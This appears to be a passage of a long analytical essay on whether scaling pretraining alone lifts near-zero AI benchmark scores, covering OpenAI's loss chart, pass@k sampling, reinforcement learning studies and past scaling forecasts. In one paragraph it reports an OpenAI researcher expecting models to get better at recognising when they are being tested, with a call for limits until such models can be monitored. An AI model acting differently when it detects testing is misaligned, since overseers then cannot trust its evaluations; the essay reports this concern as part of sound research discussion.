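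Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining continues to improve, but wishes it showed training compute instead of dates. Readers could then compare models trained with similar amounts of compute and see how much the methods had improved. Without compute figures, the 2026 fall in loss can't confirm or refute a forecast about compute alone.

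### Could the shape be a measurement artefact?

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, noting that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set alone is unlikely to produce such a large fall, because every model predicts the same text. It is more likely to make the result unrepresentative of other code.

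A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have distorted the earlier part of the series. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token covers. For example, if the old tokenizer divided a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 had an average loss of 0.91, its total loss would be 910. If the new tokenizer divided the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model would have the same total but an average of 0.96. A newer model that still averaged 0.91 would be better than GPT-4.

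Some of the flat stretch could therefore hide real progress. But the switch can't explain the fall in 2026, because it happened before any of the models on either side of the February break came out. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the size of the file, so the number of tokens doesn't affect the result.

The choice of text is harder to correct for. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous decisions that improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, the loss on code would fall more than the loss on ordinary prose, and the chart would overstate the progress that matters for a law benchmark. Patel and Han faced a similar problem. Their models had learned from different data, so they did not use loss on a fixed text to compare them.

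Pachocki accepts that the choice of text matters. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given their training data. He chose OpenAI's code because the company relies on that measurement most today.

Newer models may also have an advantage if the test code is recent. GPT-4.5's knowledge ends in October 2023, according to Artificial Analysis, so it would have to predict calls to later software libraries without having seen them in training. A model trained on more recent text would predict these calls better even if it were no better at programming.

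Such effects are unlikely to be the only reason the loss fell. OpenAI's models also improved on many benchmarks in 2026, and a chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the loss of Anthropic's models falling over time too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. He writes that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later.

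### Did mathematics become possible at a loss of 0.76?

OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and that he and his colleagues saw one solution after another to questions they had long thought about. He describes the new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity as emergent and attributes them to progress on this one measure.

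If he is right, this is the best recent example of scaling pretraining alone improving results on tasks where models score near zero, because open problems resemble the tasks in FrontierMath Erdős, where even the best models still do. A similar fall in loss might raise scores on other benchmarks too. But he gives no success rates, and the problems were not a fixed public test, so we can't calculate scores from before and after the change.

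The cause is also uncertain. thezvi accepts that the events happened but questions whether the lower loss caused them, since nearly everything about the models improves over time. Any measure that was changing steadily in 2026, such as the amount of reinforcement learning or the length of the models' reasoning, would also have had some value when the first results appeared. Unless OpenAI held those constant, we can't tell from the date of the breakthrough which one mattered.

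OpenAI also identified the threshold only after seeing the results. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted it. The academic evidence for thresholds is stronger in this respect. Du and colleagues found that models of three sizes, trained on the same data, all began to score above the floor at about the same loss, whereas OpenAI has reported one sequence of models whose data and post-training changed from model to model.

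In OpenAI's series, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses but very different abilities, so a given loss does not guarantee a given score. A low enough loss might still be necessary for solving open problems. Microsoft could test that by giving MAI-2 Base extensive post-training in mathematics. If the finished model solved comparable problems, a loss of 0.819 would be low enough, and 0.76 would not be required. If it failed, the cause might still be its post-training rather than its loss.

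Pachocki acknowledges that log-perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Researchers at Google DeepMind similarly caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

### What OpenAI expects next

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them, and wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor such models well enough. The post does not specify a first limit or a date for setting one.

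At the rate Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months. At the earlier rate, it would take roughly three years or more. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a great many new pretraining methods as soon as 2027, which would get the loss to that range sooner. In that case the loss would fall mainly because of better methods, so abilities that appeared at 0.70 would be weak evidence of what more compute could have achieved with the old methods.

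Pachocki doesn't name a specific ability in his forecast, so almost any impressive new one would fit it. A more informative forecast would have OpenAI choose several benchmarks where models score near zero now and predict which of them would pass 10% at a loss of 0.70. To test the prediction, the company could then give the new base model and an older one the same post-training and test-time compute.

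## How much can a pretrained model do without further training?

OpenAI's loss figures don't show how much of a finished model's ability was already in its base model. If most of it was, much of the finished model's benchmark score is due to pretraining, even where the base model scores zero. If post-training created the ability, a larger pretraining run may contribute little.

### Why one attempt can mislead

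A base model may be able to solve a problem and still fail a test that allows only one attempt. It may continue the question instead of answering it, as base models tend to do, or make a mistake it usually avoids. Giving the model many attempts shows whether it ever produces a correct solution.

The calculation for Greenblatt's 2,048 programs works for any number of attempts, k, as long as they are independent:

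pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model's success rate per attempt, p, is 0.1%, it has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a set of more than k attempts. They count the correct ones and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts include at least one of them. For example, if one of ten attempts is correct, half of all groups of five include it, so the estimated pass@5 is 50%.

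The formula applies to a single problem, so applying it to a benchmark's average success rate can be misleading. If every problem has a success rate of 0.1%, 1,000 attempts at each will solve about 63% of them. If one problem in a hundred has a success rate of 10% and the rest have no chance, the average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts at each will solve only 1% of them.

Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Google's small Gemma-2B model 10,000 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. It solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If all the problems had been equally hard, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86%, so the model's chance of solving most of them in a single attempt must have been well below 0.02%.

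The eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved nothing on CodeContests even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contained too little code. Gemma-2B and the Pythia models would all have scored about zero on an ordinary test, but only Gemma-2B turned out to have some ability.

Sampling can also show that a model is better before its ordinary score rises. Brown and colleagues plotted pass@k against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale and found that models from the same family had similarly shaped curves, shifted sideways. A stronger model might need 100 attempts to reach a score that a weaker one reaches with 1,000. Hints also reveal differences between models that ordinary scores don't show, but unlike sampling, they require a worked solution.

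Greenblatt could check each program automatically, but on many benchmarks nothing can reliably pick out the correct attempt, so a high pass@k doesn't lead to a high score. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of a sample of mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to select the right answer by majority vote or with a model that rates answers, but over the same range the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

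### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared open models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after it.

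With one attempt, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 821 difficult mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| Model | Score with 1 attempt | Score with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% |
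| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time, for an average of 3%. Training raises the first rate to 60% and reduces the second to zero. The average rises to 30%, but the trained model can never solve the second problem, which the base model would have a 92% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

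Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen base model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. Over many attempts, the base model solved 23 of the problems at least once. The version with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which were among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

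*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller Qwen model. It examines 29 school-level word problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Most of the gain from short training came from better formatting, though longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

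Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Five of six, excluding one ambiguous case, had at least one valid solution. The pattern was similar in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing may therefore inflate the base models' scores but is unlikely to explain the whole result.

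The conclusion applies to the training that Yue and colleagues tested, which was small in scale by the standards of frontier developers. They leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would let a model solve problems that its base model can't. They also found that fine-tuning a Qwen model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did add new abilities. The fine-tuned model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

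### Problems that only the trained model solves

Later work found cases where reinforcement learning goes further. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) cite ProRL, a 2025 project, for the claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Their own experiment uses an artificial language, so they know exactly what the model saw in pretraining.

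The language consists of rules for replacing short strings with single letters. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In pretraining, a small model saw long chains of such replacements, one at a time. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a single letter and received a reward only if the final letter was right. The harder problems took more steps than the answer's length limit allowed, so the model needed shortcuts.

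The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps into one, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

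Scoring zero after 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that the base model could never succeed. But it failed about 33,000 times in total, which puts its average success rate below roughly 1 in 10,000. No developer could have used an ability that rare, so the training made a real difference.

The model learned from easier problems first. Its training set contained only the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, and more than half of it came from the easiest level. These easier problems supplied the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs. In the common method that Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, analyse, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program scores each attempt like this:

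score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Cai and colleagues got around this by adding solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems that the model barely solved, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so the result resembles the DeepSeek-R1 case and doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone extended the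 models' abilities.

These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. Short training on a fixed set of problems mostly draws out abilities the model already has, but longer training can teach it new methods if it has the component skills and can practise on problems it sometimes solves. A developer might therefore raise a near-zero benchmark score by training on easier versions of the tasks, without a larger pretraining run.

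### Base models that can't operate the tools

Many near-zero benchmarks require a model to act as an agent, issuing commands in an exact format and responding to the results. Base models often can't do this at all. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), Yu, Bukharin and colleagues tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix. With one attempt per task, five scored 0.0%, including the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose post-trained version scores 80.6%.

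The only base model to score above zero was from Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 family, at 20.2%. Three of the other five families score higher than Qwen after post-training, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen base model was simply more familiar with the format of agent conversations.

To see what the other base models could do, they used recordings of stronger agents completing similar tasks. They replayed each recording and ran the project's tests after every change to the code. The first change that made the tests pass marks what they call the decisive step. They then gave the base model everything that came before this step and measured its ability in three ways:

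- They calculated how much probability the base model gave to the action that the stronger agent took.
- They had the base model choose between that action and three alternatives that failed the tests.
- They let the base model continue the task itself, with up to 32 attempts, and ran the tests on the results.

Yu and colleagues compared ten base models' scores on these measures with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the models' post-trained versions. When the measures used recordings from a separate benchmark, the rank correlations were 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95 respectively. Scores on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems that OpenAI used for its GPT-4 forecast, correlated at −0.39. Letting the base models reason in writing before they chose raised the multiple-choice measure's correlation only from 0.81 to 0.87, so their immediate answers already contained most of the useful information.

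The study covers only ten models and gives no margins of error. The base models also had an easier job than a real agent, because they took over when the stronger agent was one step from success. Still, the results show that base models can differ greatly even when they all score zero on the full task.

Yu and colleagues also found that one model scored zero because of an overloaded server. The server returned no answer when it received too many requests, and the testing software counted this as a failed attempt. The model scored 34.7% when they ran the test again.

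### How much did reasoning training add at the frontier?

On Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark scores, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among models with reasoning training, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The difference reflects more than reasoning training, because the two trends cover mostly different years and developers also changed their base models, data and spending. Epoch also classified models only roughly, counting every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

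Non-reasoning models improved unevenly. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's lead a year later, scored only 126.5. Over the following year, the best score among models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Their progress had therefore already sped up, to a rate not far below 14 points a year. These early scores are uncertain by several points, but they make it harder to attribute the whole acceleration to reasoning.

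Pairs of models with the same pretraining give a better estimate. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points. In July 2025, Alibaba released two updated versions of its Qwen3-235B model, and the one trained to reason at length scored 5.7 points higher than the other. Both gains came without extra pretraining and were about as large as a year of progress on the non-reasoning trend.

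A larger pretraining run and other improvements together raised GPT-4.5's score 11 points above GPT-4's, so both larger pretraining runs and reasoning training seem to help on ordinary benchmarks.

Part of the gain from reasoning training comes from using more compute at test time. Toby Ord argues that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from their ability to make good use of much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. For answers of a fixed length, the training helped noticeably but much less.

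### Does a larger base model gain more from the same training?

A larger base model could give reinforcement learning more successes to build on. With eight attempts at each training problem, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the effect could be large:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |

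If a larger pretraining run raised the success rate from 0.1% to 1%, the base model would still score only 1% when prompted, but reinforcement learning would get nearly ten times as many useful groups from the same number of attempts. If the success rate remained at zero, the larger run would make no difference on those problems.

The best direct evidence comes from fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues gave three base models identical training, 1,000 steps on the same 16.8 billion tokens:

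| Base model | SWE-bench Verified before | Success from the decisive step, 32 attempts | SWE-bench Verified after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.0% | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.0% | 34.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 20.2% | 46.9% | 61.2% |

Nvidia's two Nemotron models both scored zero on SWE-bench Verified at the start. After the same training, the larger one, Super, scored nearly 25 points higher than Nano. As in the invented contract benchmark at the beginning, a difference between the base models became visible only after post-training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the two models may also differ in design and training text. SWE-bench Verified also isn't a benchmark where finished models score near zero.

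The content of the pretraining text matters as well as the amount. When Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the mixture of steps in their artificial pretraining text, the strategies that emerged in reinforcement learning depended on whether the model had learned to chain the right steps together. More pretraining on text that lacks such chains might therefore help less than one would expect from the table of success rates.

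### How much compute does reinforcement learning need?

If developers could simply add more reinforcement learning, they might not need larger base models. Ord argued in October 2025 that this would soon become very expensive. His estimate has three steps:

1. On a chart that OpenAI published for o1, using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times more test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain.
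2. Earlier research suggests that 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4, is worth about 1,000 times more test-time compute.
3. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, so the same gain from reinforcement learning would take six, or a million times more compute.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was nevertheless cheap at first because developers started with so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it already did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

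The figure of a million is very rough. OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its compute axis, and the first step relies mainly on one mathematics competition, where scores were well above zero. Better methods could also make reinforcement learning more efficient. But if Ord is even approximately right, developers will have a stronger reason to return to pretraining once they have used up the gains that take little compute.

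Developers who scaled up pretraining would probably not keep post-training fixed. With 100 times more pretraining compute, a run that scales parameters and data equally produces a model with ten times as many parameters, so the same reinforcement learning takes about ten times as much compute. If the two phases had used equal compute before, reinforcement learning would fall from half of the total to about 9%. Developers would have little reason to keep its share that low, so assuming a fixed post-training recipe probably understates what larger pretraining runs would achieve in practice.

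### The answer on each reading

On the strict reading, scaling pretraining alone probably wouldn't lift most of today's near-zero benchmarks. ProgramBench, AA-Briefcase and GDPx all involve long tasks, and a base model that can't reliably operate the tools will fail them whatever else it has learned. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored zero on much easier agent tasks. A developer could add recordings of agents to the pretraining text, but that would change the data as well as the scale. Scaling is more likely to help on tests that need only a short written answer, such as GSM8K, where Delphi's largest base model rose well above zero.

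If the post-training recipe stays fixed, a rise is much more plausible. Post-training already teaches models to use tools, so a better base model could raise scores directly, as the comparison of the two Nemotron models suggests. How much extra compute this would take is unknown, because nobody has published the same comparison for frontier base models that differ only in scale. The amount would also depend on the benchmark. More pretraining is most likely to help where the current base model succeeds occasionally, or can finish a task that a stronger agent has started. Neither can be checked in advance for an open Erdős conjecture, because there is no successful attempt to replay.

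## What have researchers predicted, and how did it turn out?

No developer has published a controlled test of scaling pretraining alone at the frontier, but researchers have been predicting its effects since 2020, and some of their predictions are now old enough to check. These researchers hold quite different views of what pretraining does.

### Scale keeps bringing new abilities

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). OpenAI had just shown that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although it had been trained only to predict text. Gwern argued that this ability came from scale and from the variety of the training text. On this view, if the text contains enough different kinds of task, learning each one separately becomes inefficient, and training favours a network that can learn new tasks.

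Gwern mainly argues that small further reductions in loss should bring the most valuable abilities, because the errors that remain as loss falls are in logic, common sense and causation. A model that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character (bits use base-2 logarithms). Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. Later gains are tiny. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the mistakes. Gwern estimates that people have a loss of about 0.7 bits, over 0.4 bits lower than the models of the time, and attributes the gap to these remaining errors.

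He also gave reasons for doubt, saying that learning such things might take more text than exists, or that models might stop improving because their design was wrong. He counted Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, among the believers. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) quotes Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, as guessing that a shortage of data "will not be a blocker". OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki defended a similar view in November 2026, attributing new abilities to the falling loss.

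Gwern made few predictions that anyone can check. He calculated that using a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but said he did not know what abilities this would bring. He also guessed that models would master WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't check this guess.

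GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, not half as Gwern writes. He compares GPT-2's loss in bits (3.3) with GPT-3's in natural-logarithm units (1.73), but GPT-2's loss in those units was about 2.3. The correction helps his argument, because it means the same new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss.

### Pretraining stores skills but does not teach adaptation

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, thinks people mistake stored skills for general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC 3 and his path to AGI*, he defines general intelligence as the ability to tackle problems one has never encountered. On this view, a larger pretraining run gives a model more skills, but the model still can't solve a new kind of problem unless it can adapt while working on it. Chollet and colleagues point out that every top team in the 2024 ARC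 Prize contest used test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a model or program to each puzzle.

The strongest evidence for this view is that a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute raised GPT models' scores on the original ARC puzzles only from 0% to about 10%, though people find the puzzles easy. Gwern can't easily dismiss the benchmark as irrelevant, because in 2020 he suggested that something like Chollet's puzzles could measure the flexible abilities that standard language tests missed.

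Chollet changed his expectations when the o3 preview scored 75.7% in December 2024. He called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuitions about AI would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024). But he was updating his view of reasoning models. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that he still thinks larger models and more data are reaching their limits on such tasks.

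### Pretraining works but no longer leads

Around the start of 2026, Toby Ord argued that pretraining's contribution to progress had fallen by about half, though he accepts that the scaling laws may continue to hold. Frontier training compute used to grow more than tenfold a year and was now growing less than threefold. A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude, so this slowdown alone would roughly halve the effect.

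Ord also thinks each tenfold increase brings less practical benefit than before, possibly because developers have already used all the books and can add only poorer text. He notes that OpenAI's leading model at the time had used only about twice GPT-4's total training compute, and that the much larger GPT-4.5 disappointed the company, which soon withdrew it. xAI had scaled up the most, but he ranked its model only about fifth.

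The ranking is weak evidence because companies also differ in their methods. Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI's Grok 4 lacked improvements its rivals had made. Early disappointment with a model is not conclusive either. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that many people first dismissed GPT-3 because it was over 100 times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better.

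Press reports in late 2024 supported Ord's view. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites reports from Bloomberg and The Information that large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also gives a rival explanation from SemiAnalysis, which claimed that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as expected. Anthropic supposedly used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge that model's output. Running a large model was expensive, and Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, compared with $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If SemiAnalysis is right, some of the benefit of a larger pretraining run appeared in a smaller model's scores.

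### Pretraining paused for lack of hardware

Vladimir Nesov and researchers at Epoch AI attribute the slowdown mainly to a shortage of chips. In 2025, Nesov argued that people were judging scaling by too small an increase in compute. GPT-4.5 was much better than the original GPT-4, but people compared it with newer models that may have had a third of its compute. He expected systems between 2028 and 2030 to allow at least 120 times GPT-4.5's compute, and it is hard to predict the effect of such a large increase from the effect of a threefold one. He thinks a tenfold increase might do very little even if a 500-fold one brings a qualitative change.

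Nesov also expects reasoning models to encourage larger pretraining runs, because they make a base model more useful and so make it easier to raise money for the next one. New hardware also makes large models cheaper to run. He estimates that the best model size for a run as large as GPT-4.5's is about 7 trillion parameters. The usual Nvidia servers had 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, too little to hold such a model, but the racks that arrived in 2025 have 13.7 terabytes.

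Others in the industry agreed that the pause was temporary. Transformer quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, as saying that pretraining "isn't dead" and would resume scaling once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Epoch's researchers predicted that GPT-6 would use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without a compute figure, so the forecast can't be checked, though the fall in OpenAI's published losses is consistent with it.

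Ord and Nesov disagree less than their conclusions suggest, as Ord has said. Both accept the scaling laws and the slower growth of compute. They differ on whether the slowdown will last and how much the next few orders of magnitude of compute will help.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden made the most careful early forecast. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used the published scores of eight GPT-3 models of different sizes:

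1. He rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0% and his estimate of the best possible score as 100%.
2. He plotted the scores against loss instead of model size. All eight models had learned from the same amount of text, so the small ones were unusually well trained for their size.
3. He fitted S-shaped curves and extended them to lower losses.
4. He used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute each loss would take.

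Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least about three orders of magnitude more compute. He thought it more likely than not that five or six would be enough, and that better methods might reduce that by one.

Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose very fast. Finnveden suspected that these were narrow tasks with a trick to them, and expected fewer surprises on broader ones. On ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, even the largest GPT-3 model scored barely above chance. Finnveden did not extrapolate the ANLI scores, so his forecast leaves out the test that most resembles a near-zero benchmark.

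In 2023, Finnveden compared his trends with GPT-4. OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he had used:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | Better |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | As expected |
| WinoGrande | What pronouns refer to | Worse |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | Worse |

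GPT-4's average score was on trend. Finnveden found this slightly disappointing, because he would have expected better methods and fine-tuning to put it above the trend. He had also replaced the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues with Chinchilla's, which predict faster progress, so the comparison isn't an exact test of his original forecast. He now estimated that an average of 90% was about one further order of magnitude away, and 95% about three.

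Of these forecasts, this one comes closest to testing pretraining alone, because it links scores to loss and relies on prompting. But it isn't a clean test, because GPT-4's training data and methods were also new. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) supports the general approach. It found that overall performance on BIG-Bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-curve across 36 model sizes and five orders of magnitude of compute. But an average can rise smoothly while many individual tasks stay at zero, as BIG-Bench results show.

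The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical forecast from the years after GPT-3, did worse. It predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would more easily produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. GPT-4 was later almost perfect on a logic task where the largest GPT-3 model had scored near zero, and developers went on to build reasoning models that solve research-level mathematics. Those models depended on reinforcement learning, so their success is evidence against the forecast for AI progress overall, but it doesn't show what larger pretraining runs would have achieved alone.

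### Patel's believer and sceptic

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his essay in December 2023 as a debate between two invented characters. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. That forecast is still open, and it was never about pretraining alone. But his characters made more specific claims:

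| Claim in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sceptic: developers will run out of high-quality text in 2024 | Alibaba and Meta later reported training on 36 and 40 trillion tokens, of unknown average quality |
| Sceptic: writing a convincing scientific paper will take a model trained with 10³⁵ FLOP | OpenAI reported groundbreaking mathematical results in 2026, when the largest training system could do a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
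| Sceptic: nobody has shown that reinforcement learning increases a model's underlying abilities | Later experiments found cases where it does, although short training mostly draws out existing abilities |
| Sceptic: models are terrible at long tasks, with GPT-4 at 1.7% and Claude 2 at 4.8% on SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a selected part of the benchmark |
| Believer: once a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, reinforcement learning can raise that to 10 and then 90 | Scores rose steeply on tasks that a computer can check |

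SWE-bench is the most useful case because its scores started near zero. The believer correctly predicted that they would rise and gave a plausible account of how. But the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro still scores 0.0%, so under a strict reading of the question, pretraining alone did not raise the score. Post-training may still have needed a better base model to work.

The estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP was for a scaled-up version of a 2023 model to write a whole paper that readers would take for human work, so the mathematical results don't strictly refute it. But a gap of more than seven orders of magnitude is too large for that definition to explain. Either the estimate was far too high or other methods replaced an enormous amount of scaling.

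The believer overestimated how much pretraining the next generations would use. He described a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute as "GPT-6 level". The largest system of 2026 could train a model with only about 200 times GPT-4's compute, so GPT-6 Astra almost certainly used far less than 10,000 times. Model names don't correspond to fixed levels of ability, but developers clearly made a lot of progress with less pretraining than he expected.

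### Forecasts about ARC-AGI

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score by sampling thousands of programs per puzzle, then discussed with forum readers how far language models could go. He wasn't sure what Chollet considered unlikely, but said he and Chollet could disagree, for example, about how well the same method would do with the best multimodal model two years later.

By December 2024, ARC Prize listed two teams that had beaten Greenblatt's 43% on the semi-private test, with 53.6% and 47.5%. By 2026, the best models scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-1. These results suggest that his method would also have done much better with a new model, but they come from other methods, so they don't answer his question exactly. Even an exact answer wouldn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because any 2026 model has new post-training as well as new pretraining.

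Chollet and colleagues at ARC Prize make a stronger claim about scale, that ARC-AGI-1 saw little progress while the size of base model training runs grew 50,000-fold. That figure is roughly right if one starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which took about 10²¹ FLOP to train by Transformer's comparison. Multiplying by 50,000 gives 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-4 took. The claim has held up fairly well as a description of pretraining.

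ARC Prize predicted that "log-linear scaling", in which each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same number of points, would not be enough to beat ARC-AGI-2. It expected that beating the benchmark would take new methods of adaptation or entirely new systems. In mid-2025, ARC Prize called the benchmark "completely unsolved" and wrote that it could "very confidently say" that AGI still needed new ideas. The leading reasoning systems had all scored poorly, which it took as a sign that they shared the same limitations.

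Those limitations did not last long: the best reported scores passed 90% in 2026. Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as a new idea. *ARC Prize 2025* names the defining theme of that year as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve its solution to a puzzle. The top contest entry scored 24% on the private test. ARC Prize can treat such loops as the new idea it asked for, while a critic could describe the later gains as more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Neither interpretation has much to do with pretraining, for which the relevant result is still the 0.0% that models without extended reasoning scored in 2025.

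### Are the missing abilities on the loss curve at all?

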